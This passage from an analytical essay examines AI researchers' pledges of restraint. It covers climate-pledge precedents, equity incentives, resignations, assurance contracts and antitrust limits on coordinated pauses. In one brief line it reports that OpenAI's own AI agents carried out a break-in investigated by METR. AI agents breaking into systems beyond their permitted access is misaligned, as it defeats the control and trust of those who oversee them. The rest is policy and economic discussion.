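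A common cause could have produced the cluster of exits without any imitation, since state officials were investigating all six Wall Street banks and Texas was also investigating Barclays. The Canadian, Japanese and Swiss exits are somewhat better evidence of imitation, but those banks also do business in the United States and could have feared being investigated too.

A less political explanation is that the promise was becoming harder to keep. Banks that joined in 2021 had to set targets, and later they had to act on them. Corporate Knights' *Mark Carney's Net-Zero Banking Alliance is done. Now what?* observes that many leading members left as they came under pressure to make short-term cuts in fossil fuel business. That may explain some exits, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after the rules had loosened. Banks based in the European Union mostly stayed. OGN's *EU-based banks remain committed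 to NZBA's objectives* suggests this may be because the EU's own climate goal is legally binding and the European Central Bank presses banks on climate risk.

### Whether membership changed lending

Sastry and colleagues used the European Central Bank's register of company loans, which covers 331 banking groups, 34 of them in the alliance. They measured how a member's lending to the sectors it had targeted changed after it joined, compared with its lending to other sectors, and compared this with the pattern at banks that had not joined. Some tests included only companies that borrowed from both members and non-members, so that a company's falling demand for credit would not look like a bank's decision to lend it less.

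They found no difference between members and other banks, and their 95% confidence interval rules out an effect larger than 2.6%. Members did not increase their financing of renewable power projects any faster, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut emissions. Members did gain from joining, as their overall environmental, social and governance ratings rose by more than half a notch on average. A full notch is the step from AA to AAA.

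The study appeared in 2024 and the targets are for 2030, so it can't rule out later cuts. *Walking the Talk?* (2025), a survey of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries, offers more favourable evidence. It reports that banks which had signed international climate initiatives had stronger green lending practices, and that their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. But greener banks may have been more willing to sign. The European study is the better test of whether joining changed anything, because it follows the same banks before and after they joined.

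A bank could leave without changing its lending if membership had not changed it. Most of the departing banks said that leaving did not affect their own climate goals. By March 2025, however, Wells Fargo had dropped its 2030 and 2050 goals, while the other five large US banks still had theirs, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*.

The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, has followed large banks since then. Its *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* describes banks replacing words such as "commitment" and "target" with "ambition". Its *State of the Banking Transition 2026*, published in October, covers 36 banks and finds that they have become less ambitious overall in three years and that some have cancelled commitments outright. None set a new 2030 target in 2026, but this is a weaker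 sign of retreat than it sounds because most already had targets for sectors such as oil and gas, and 2030 was only four years off.

### Removing lapsed commitments in public

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether companies' targets are consistent with climate science, has tried publicity as a penalty. Companies that commit to setting a target have 24 months to submit one. The initiative used to silently remove companies that missed the deadline, but since early 2023 it has marked them "commitment removed" on its public list.

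In March 2024 the Science Based Targets initiative revealed that 239 of the 590 companies in a review of net-zero pledges, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, had missed the deadline for submitting a plan, according to Bloomberg's *CO2 Watchdog Delists Net Zero Pledges of More Than 200 Companies*. Missing that deadline is different from missing an emissions target. Nearly 60% of the 239 companies had nearer-term targets in place, according to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*. Microsoft's *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) states that the removal of its net-zero commitment did not affect the company's goals.

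Despite the embarrassment, only 17 of the 239 companies (7%) later had net-zero targets validated by the initiative, according to Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi*. Some turned to other schemes, and removal from SBTi's list is a weak penalty when a company can find a more lenient scheme. Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice* gives the example of the retailer Carrefour, which obtained validation elsewhere for a commitment that might have failed SBTi's test because it left out supply-chain emissions.

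Public removal does not seem to have deterred new companies. SBTi's *Corporate climate target-setting up 40% in 2025* (2026) reports that 9,764 companies had validated targets at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier, and that the number of validated net-zero targets grew by 61%. These are counts of promises, which may not lead to lower emissions. In June 2026 the initiative published a new version of its standard, which makes companies more accountable for carrying out their targets, according to Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published* (2026).

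### Targets met, and work continued quietly

Most companies met their targets even though the penalties for missing them were weak. Of the 721 that reported an outcome for 2020, 633, or 88%, succeeded. Even if every target that disappeared is counted as a failure, 61% of all 1,041 companies met theirs. Some of the targets were surely easy, but a company may also meet a difficult one because the cuts save money or because its managers believe in them.

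Some companies have kept pursuing their climate goals while saying less about them. Arvin Vohra, whose firm Redaptive sells energy-saving equipment, told ESG Dive that several banks that had left the alliance were still clients, and that companies now wanted to pursue their goals as quietly as possible. Because of his business, Vohra had an interest in describing demand as healthy. Net Zero Tracker's *Companies are not ditching net zero* (2024) argues that many apparent retreats are corrections, in which companies withdraw carbon neutrality claims they could never support.

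Companies can also retreat from a target without saying so. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) describes companies that leave the original pledge standing while quietly changing its scope or abandoning parts of it. When a company stops talking about its target, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is still cutting emissions or has given up.

### Arranging a real penalty

A signatory who doubts that the public will keep watching can arrange a penalty that doesn't depend on it.

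| Tool | What triggers the loss | Use for one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A referee decides that the signatory broke the promise | Practical for a short, precise pledge |
| Contract | Another party sues and wins | Possible, but hard to enforce |
| Liability for misleading statements | A court or regulator finds that a statement deceived investors or customers | Very limited |
| Pay tied to a target | An employer withholds a bonus | Requires the employer's agreement |

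A deposit is the simplest way to raise the cost of breaking a pledge. The researcher gives money to a third party, who returns it at the end of the pledge or passes it to a named charity if a referee finds a breach. In the earlier invented example, a researcher with expected losses of $330,000 broke the pledge for a weapons job paying an extra $600,000 a year. With a 90% chance of detection, a $300,000 deposit would make up the difference for one year. But the researcher would receive the extra pay every year and could forfeit the deposit only once, so covering five years in the job would take $1.5 million.

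Few researchers could lock up that much. Deposits are better at closing small gaps. In the example, if the premium stays at $300,000 and colleagues forget the pledge, a deposit of about $67,000 would be enough for a year.

Contracts are harder to use. In English and American law, a public promise usually isn't a contract, because nobody has given anything in return for it. Researchers could exchange promises with one another, but a court would have to decide what one signer loses when another takes a forbidden job. They could agree on the damages in advance, though courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the interest it protects. California law, which covers many AI companies, voids most contracts that stop people from practising a lawful profession. A promise to stay out of AI development might be unenforceable there even if the researcher wanted it enforced.

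Liability for misleading statements applies mainly to organisations that sell something or raise money. It usually covers false statements about facts or present intentions, and a promise that is later broken was not necessarily false when it was made. US securities law also protects many forecasts that come with adequate warnings. A company that says "we test every model before release" therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that says it "aims" to do so. The threat of lawsuits can make companies more honest, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to replace "commitment" with "ambition". A researcher who signs an open letter is rarely using it to sell anything, and so has little to fear from these laws.

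### How far the comparison extends to individuals

Corporate climate targets resemble the promises of AI companies more than those of individual researchers. A company can miss an emissions target despite an honest effort, because its emissions depend on sales, suppliers and technology. A researcher who has promised not to take a certain kind of job can keep the promise by declining the job. Breaking that promise is deliberate and easier to condemn, so a researcher who does so may face more than the small penalties companies face for missing climate targets.

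Researchers' pledges also have a different audience from corporate climate targets. No agency raises a researcher's rating for signing a pledge, so researchers have less reason than companies to sign insincerely. Few newspaper readers remember an airline's emissions target, but a researcher's colleagues may well remember a pledge, and some of them will sit on hiring committees or review grants. Colleagues can penalize a breach only if they learn of it, however, and much of the work inside AI companies is secret.

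Outside pressure to break a promise can also hurt an individual more than a company. A large bank that lost its business with Texas would still have had customers elsewhere and could afford lawyers to fight the investigation. A researcher whose only employer demands work the pledge forbids may have to choose between the pledge and most of their income.

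## Pay, equity and other job offers

An AI researcher who quits to keep a promise of restraint gives up salary, shares, and access to computing power and unreleased models that few other employers can offer. At the most successful companies, the shares are now worth far more than the salary.

### What employees own

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. At that price, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in stock, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*. Very large holdings among early employees raise that average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million, so the typical holding may be nearer $10 million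 than $44 million.

These are pre-tax paper values, and they change quickly. The stock first traded publicly at $111.50 but had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Figures for OpenAI are older. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that the company's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

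Employees earn their shares gradually through vesting. A typical grant vests over four years, often with nothing for the first several months, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. Even vested shares may be hard to sell, because staff at a private company usually have to wait for it to arrange a sale. Fore reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 earnings.

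An employee with most of their wealth in one company also has a financial reason to oppose restraint by that company. If a pause in training cut Anthropic's share price by a fifth (an invented figure), an employee with $44 million in stock would lose almost $9 million without changing jobs. Giving the money away doesn't entirely remove this incentive. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, but the size of their donations still depends on the share price.

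### Leaving halfway through a grant

Suppose a researcher receives a salary of $500,000 and shares worth $4 million, which vest evenly over four years. After two years, the employer does something the researcher had promised to quit over, and the best alternative is a non-profit job paying $150,000. These figures are invented.

| | Share price unchanged | Share price tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares, which the researcher keeps | $2 million | $6 million |
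| Unvested shares, which the researcher loses | $2 million | $6 million |
| Salary lost over the next two years | $0.7 million | $0.7 million |
| Total cost of leaving | $2.7 million | $6.7 million |

The rise in the share price more than doubles the cost of keeping the promise, even though the promise and the job are the same. At the higher price, staying is worth $3.35 million a year, about ten times the $330,000 that was enough to keep the researcher in the earlier example from taking a weapons job.

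The researcher may also be tempted to postpone leaving. At the tripled price, shares worth $1.5 million would vest over another six months. A researcher who stayed until the end of the grant would lose none of its shares, but many companies make new grants every year, so some shares would always be unvested.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and many companies give departing employees only about 90 days to use it. At a private company, employees may have to pay for the shares, and owe tax on their increase in value, before they can sell any.

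### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave a company. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he expected to lose his equity as a result, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

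After the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo therefore lost much less by refusing than he had been prepared to lose. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

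OpenAI's clause hardly affected employees who left quietly, but it made speaking out expensive. Former employees are among the few people who know whether an AI company has kept its promises, so an agreement like this can keep broken commitments hidden even if the company never enforces it.

### The threat to leave for Microsoft

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join him at Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. Altman returned within five days, with a mostly new board.

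Employees risked little by signing. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match their pay. Those who moved would have kept their colleagues, their chief executive and much the same work. Since nearly everyone had signed, the board could hardly punish individuals. Many signers also had a financial stake in Altman's return, because OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

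Nobody knows how many would have moved, because the board backed down first. But the episode shows how much power AI researchers have when another employer will hire them all. It is weaker evidence that they would act together to slow AI down. In a walkout like the one proposed for employees of the leading laboratories, they would give up the work itself, and no rival would have a commercial reason to pay them for that.

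### Resignations and dismissals in autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which AI models learn from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and left the industry. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026). He considered Anthropic's safety efforts genuine but thought no company could build such a system responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

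Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and its employees had to stay for six before any shares vested, Mills (2026) reported for Axios. If he had stayed, his first shares would have vested shortly before the company went public. He left without them, so he said he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believes his forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast correct. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he was not giving up all his wealth from AI. He does not appear to have made an earlier promise that obliged him to leave.

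Employees who stay and raise concerns take risks too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

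Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

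Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company can have good reasons to protect secrets even from people doing safety work. But the dismissals may discourage other employees, who now have to guess how much they can tell an evaluator without risking their jobs and unvested shares. The three researchers feared that how the company had talked about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

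On 8 October, Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter urging researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. The letter offers them an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded that aims to build AI that will not scheme against people. According to the letter, Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. That is a large sum for a non-profit, but less than the paper wealth of five average Anthropic employees. Bengio has an interest in their leaving, since LawZero needs staff.

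### Who can afford to leave

Vested wealth can make leaving easier. Someone who has sold $5 million of shares can live without a salary for decades, even if leaving means losing another $5 million. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had been in their jobs for years and had presumably vested their stock. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich employees would leave.

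The same stock can make it harder for some people to leave and easier for others. A recent hire with a large unvested grant and little in the bank has the most to lose relative to their savings. An early employee who has sold enough to retire may find it much easier to keep a promise, although many such people will leave for reasons unrelated to safety.

Visa rules can also make it harder for foreign staff to quit. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after resigning or being dismissed to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A visa holder needs a sponsor even if they could live without pay. Quitting may also delay an application for permanent residence. This affects many AI researchers. In 2022, by the think tank MacroPolo's count, nearly two-thirds of the leading ones at American institutions had earned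 their first degree abroad.

### Reasons for staying, and the replies

Many researchers who fear AI still think they should stay. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, stayed after publicly backing Coxon's account of the danger and putting the risk that AI kills everyone over the next decade at more than 10%.

A common argument for taking a job one objects to is that someone else would do the work anyway. Philosophers have discussed it at least since Bernard Williams' *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), which describes George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams objects to judging the choice only by its outcome, which treats George's convictions as one more consequence to weigh. A researcher who agrees with Williams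 can refuse the work without claiming that refusal will slow it down.

The argument is also weaker than it sounds when judged only by outcomes. Suppose a researcher speeds up a company's progress by 1% and a replacement would do 80% as well. Leaving still slows the company by 0.2%, and if the replacement comes from a rival, the rival slows down too. Companies compete hard for particular researchers, which suggests that others can't easily do the same work. But AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so individual researchers may become easier to replace.

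Companies make a similar argument about themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks, arguing that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate. Bengio rejects this kind of reasoning because no company, and neither the United States nor China, is prepared to build advanced AI safely. That is a strong reason for everyone to stop, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's argument, because it doesn't show that the others would be any safer if one company stopped.

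Other researchers stay to influence their companies from inside. Bengio accepts that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but thinks that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that such influence can end abruptly. Yet if everyone who worries about safety leaves, the people who remain will be less concerned about it. Something similar happened at some Elsevier journals after reform-minded editors resigned. Researchers who rely on this argument could test it by writing down what they expect to change within a year and what would make them leave, since otherwise they can always hope to have influence later.

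A third group says that their own work is safe because they study how to control models or protect them from theft. Coxon, who trained models, could not have said this. But safety work can also make the next model easier to release. It probably helps if the company would release the model anyway, but it may speed up the race if the company would otherwise have to wait.

None of these arguments is about money, but a researcher with millions in unvested shares has a reason to find them convincing. Bengio says that for years he believed "what I needed to believe" to continue his research. He was a university professor at the time, so people can reason this way without shares, because they love the work. An argument can also be correct when the person making it profits from it.

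### Does money change principled conduct?

The best evidence comes from outside AI. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances, and that the misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. This fits the idea that equity discourages employees from reporting misconduct, but the options were not granted at random, so companies that granted more may have differed in other ways.

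Money can also encourage people to speak up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, they reportedly lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

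Findings about small temptations may not apply to large ones. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets in 40 countries. People were more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained about $13 (51%) than when it contained no money (40%), and the rate rose further in the three countries where the team also tried about $94. Many people evidently dislike feeling like thieves, but nobody has tested whether that would stop them from keeping $6 million.

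The evidence on AI researchers comes from a handful of well-known cases. Kokotajlo and Coxon show that some people will risk or give up a great deal, but people who stayed for the money are unlikely to announce it. A better test would compare resignations shortly before and after large blocks of shares vest or become saleable. If safety-minded staff at Anthropic leave in unusual numbers after the 2026 earnings report, they had probably been staying for the money. Anyone running this test would still need to distinguish them from colleagues who wanted to retire or start a company.

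### Making it cheaper to leave

A researcher who expects to face this choice can prepare by selling shares as soon as the rules allow, so that less of their wealth depends on the employer. Keeping two years' living expenses in cash also means they don't have to take the first job on offer. Savings will not replace $6 million in unvested stock, but they can keep its loss from being ruinous.

A legal fund could pay for advice before an employee signs an exit agreement and for a defence if the company sues. It would be relatively cheap, because one lawyer can advise many people about similar contracts. It would most help employees who want to speak publicly, since those who leave quietly rarely need a defence.

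Guaranteed posts elsewhere would help more, as Microsoft's offer did in 2023. A non-profit or university could promise in advance to hire researchers who leave for reasons of conscience, and could sponsor their visas within the 60 days. A hundred such posts at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year. The researchers would still lose their shares, and the funder would have to decide who qualifies, or it might pay people who were going to leave anyway.

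Whistleblower laws address a narrower problem. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to managers with the power to act. It does not generally protect employees who go to the press, and it gives nothing to those who resign to keep a personal promise.

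## Promises that depend on others joining

A researcher who gives up a fortune in unvested shares to keep a promise may not slow AI development at all if everyone else carries on. An assurance contract reduces that risk by binding nobody until a stated number of people have signed. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project's pledges reach its target.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two players who both held back got 3 each, two who both raced got 1 each, and a player who held back alone got 0. An assurance contract removes the risk of getting 0, as long as signers keep their word. If both sign, they get 3 each, and if only one signs, the promise never takes effect and both get 1. The contract doesn't remove the temptation to cheat later, because a player who races while the other holds back still gets 5. Once the promise takes effect, signers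 need another reason to keep it, such as conscience or fear of exposure.

People may also leave the sacrifice to others. If a pledge needs 100 signers out of 1,000 employees, each may hope that 100 others will sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays everyone who signed if the pledge misses its quota. Someone who expects the pledge to fail then has a reason to sign it, which makes failure less likely. Among researchers, though, the offer could attract people who want the payment and would ignore the promise if it took effect.

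### Thresholds and chain reactions

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each deciding whether to join a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter, and the riot would end with one person.

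These crowds would look almost identical in a survey of attitudes, since their average thresholds are 49.50 and 49.51. A protest that only one employee joins may therefore have come close to including everyone.

An assurance contract can solve this problem. Suppose the same 100 people can sign a pledge that takes effect only if it gets 50 signatures. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can sign safely, because at least 49 others will act at the same time. Both crowds contain exactly 50 such people, so the pledge takes effect, and the other 50 then join one by one as their thresholds are met. But if one of the first 50 had a threshold of 60 instead, the pledge would get only 49 signatures and never take effect.

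Many people seem to act on thresholds. For *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students how much they would put into a shared fund for each average amount others might put in. About half gave more when others gave more, while about 30% gave nothing regardless of what others gave. Most of the students who gave more when others did still gave slightly less than the others, so cooperation among such people tends to shrink with repetition.

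### Conditional pledges outside AI

The neuroscientist Cooper Smout founded Free Our Knowledge, a website where researchers can pledge to adopt open-science practices once enough colleagues have signed. No one seems to have published how many of its campaigns reached their thresholds, or what the signers did afterwards.

Signers of the Free State Project, a libertarian campaign, promised to move to New Hampshire within five years once 20,000 people had signed. The campaign reached that number in 2016, more than 14 years after it began. By 2022 only about 6,000 participants had moved, some before it reached the threshold. Moving to another state is a lot to ask, and many signers had made the promise years earlier, when they may have had different jobs and families. If a conditional pledge gathers signatures slowly, its organizers should ask signers to reconfirm before it takes effect.

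The condition must also apply to the group whose cooperation the promise needs. The Public Library of Science letter had enough signers but too few complying journals, so a quota of signers would not have saved it. If the promise had taken effect only once, say, 1,000 journals had complied, signers would not have faced an obligation that few could meet.

### A conditional pledge for AI researchers

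*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes an employee pledge in the form of an assurance contract. A survey would first ask employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and if not, why. Signers would then promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for K months once N employees had signed at each of seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. During those months, they could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves N and K open.

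A website would show how many people had signed at each company, labelling the companies only as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on. It would publish signers' names only if the pledge took effect, so a signer would risk little embarrassment by withdrawing before then. Signers could use the tallies to anticipate when the pledge would take effect and arrange their finances, but waverers could also use them to decide when to withdraw. Organisers could reduce that problem by closing withdrawals once every company had reached 90% of its quota.

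The proposal lists several difficulties. The website would have to verify that signers worked at the listed companies without alerting their employers, and there may be no risk-free way to authenticate a work email address. Signers could lose their jobs, and some could then lose their visas. Staff at the Chinese companies might also face government scrutiny. People who changed employers would need to withdraw, and the survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board. The proposal's author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who would.

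One commenter doubted that a walkout would achieve much if progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still need their researchers but agreed that researchers may not have this influence for much longer. The commenter also wanted signers to promise to work on safety, not just to stop other work.

Requiring every company to reach its quota makes the pledge unlikely to start. If each of the seven has an 80% chance, independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is 0.8⁷, or 21%. With three companies it is 0.8³, or 51%. For even odds with seven, each would need a chance of about 91%. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a surge of signatures at one company could encourage people at another to sign, which would improve the odds. But the chance that the pledge starts can't exceed that of the company least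 likely to reach its quota. If Alibaba and DeepSeek each had a 20% chance and the other five had 80%, the pledge would have about a 1% chance of starting, assuming independence.

Leaving companies out improves the odds but shortens the pause that the others can safely take. The commenter estimated that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need at least xAI's researchers to join. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down for a month without losing the American lead over China. A reply noted that a Chinese model released in October scored about as well on a capability index as an American one from April. On those estimates, outsiders probably wouldn't catch up during a one-month pledge at three companies, but they could during a six-month one.

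According to the proposal, almost any outcome would be useful. A large tally would show that researchers were worried enough to make sacrifices, and a small one would show that the industry could not regulate itself. But officials could just as easily read a small tally as evidence that researchers were not very worried. Abu Baker also suggested a strike of two weeks to a month by AI researchers across companies and countries, but only as an idea. Neither plan appears to have gone further.

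### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that required much less of them. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing that research.

On the first day, 28 July, 1,134 people signed, 267 of them anonymously. A saved copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety.

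Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Meta was divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026).

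Because the statement is only a request, a signer who trained a more powerful model the next day would not have broken a promise. Coxon and Hubinger both signed. Coxon later left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, and neither choice conflicts with the statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

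Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signers could "just stop". This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who runs a company, but less fair to an engineer whose absence would barely affect their company. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, thought the statement understated the danger. Mowshowitz agreed in part but thought blunter wording would have lost many signatures.

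The list gives a rough idea of how the May pledge might have fared. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would each have reached a quota of 50. All other employers together supplied only 18 signatures, so xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have missed even a quota of 20. And these people were only signing a request. A quota of 50 might not slow the larger companies much, since Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, counted more than 10,000 OpenAI employees on LinkedIn. Still, the statement showed employees how many colleagues shared their concern, which might encourage some to sign a real pledge.

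### "If others do" and "unless others stop"

A promise can depend on other people in two ways. Someone who promises to stop work *if* 100 colleagues do so checks the condition once, at the start. The promise then lasts its full term, even if some colleagues go back to work. Someone who promises to stop *unless* colleagues go back to work has to keep checking, and the promise ends if they return.

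Promises of the "unless" kind can unravel. Suppose 100 researchers have stopped work, and one goes back for family reasons. A second will go back once one person has, a third once two have, and so on, up to the last, who will go back once 99 have. Each return triggers the next until everyone is back at work. But if the second researcher would instead wait for two others to go back, only the first returns. Granovetter's model of riots works the same way, except that people join instead of leaving. Departures from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance may have spread partly in this way.

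Rumours can also start the process. A researcher who wrongly believes that a rival team has resumed training may resume their own, and the rival may then resume in response.

The right to leave may, however, help two companies keep their promises, because each can threaten to resume if the other does, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That threat is weak among a thousand employees. Large groups therefore have more reason to make "if" promises, while a few companies that can check on one another may do better with "unless". A compromise is to release everyone only if an independent monthly count finds that fewer than, say, 70% are still taking part, so that one departure doesn't give others an excuse to leave.

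In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that if other leading developers verifiably slowed down or paused, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" too. The words "we expect" make this more a forecast than a promise, and the offer named no companies, date or length of pause. Some companies' safety policies contain the opposite kind of condition, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor does.

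### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

Companies that want to make conditional promises to one another face a legal obstacle that individual signers mostly don't. The Sherman Act bans restraints of trade. Under it, courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits and harms to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including many agreements to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look like one of these, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

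Safety might not be a defence even if a court weighed benefits and harms. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on that.

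The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop related work and notify the other developers, who would also stop. All of them would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The table lists the four versions of this proposal alongside Felstead's view of the risk.

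| Version | How a pause starts | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | Developers agree in advance to pause after a failed test | High; a court might condemn it outright |
| Shared auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still halts its rivals |
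| Legal requirement | A law obliges developers to test and pause | Low, because they are obeying the law |

Exact conditions, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating would make companies keep a joint promise, while also giving a plaintiff the best evidence of an agreement. Vague terms can reduce this legal risk, but they leave the companies with less reason to trust one another.

In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Five state legislators had already urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The lawsuit came six days after Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on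 12 September. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all expressed support for his call within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

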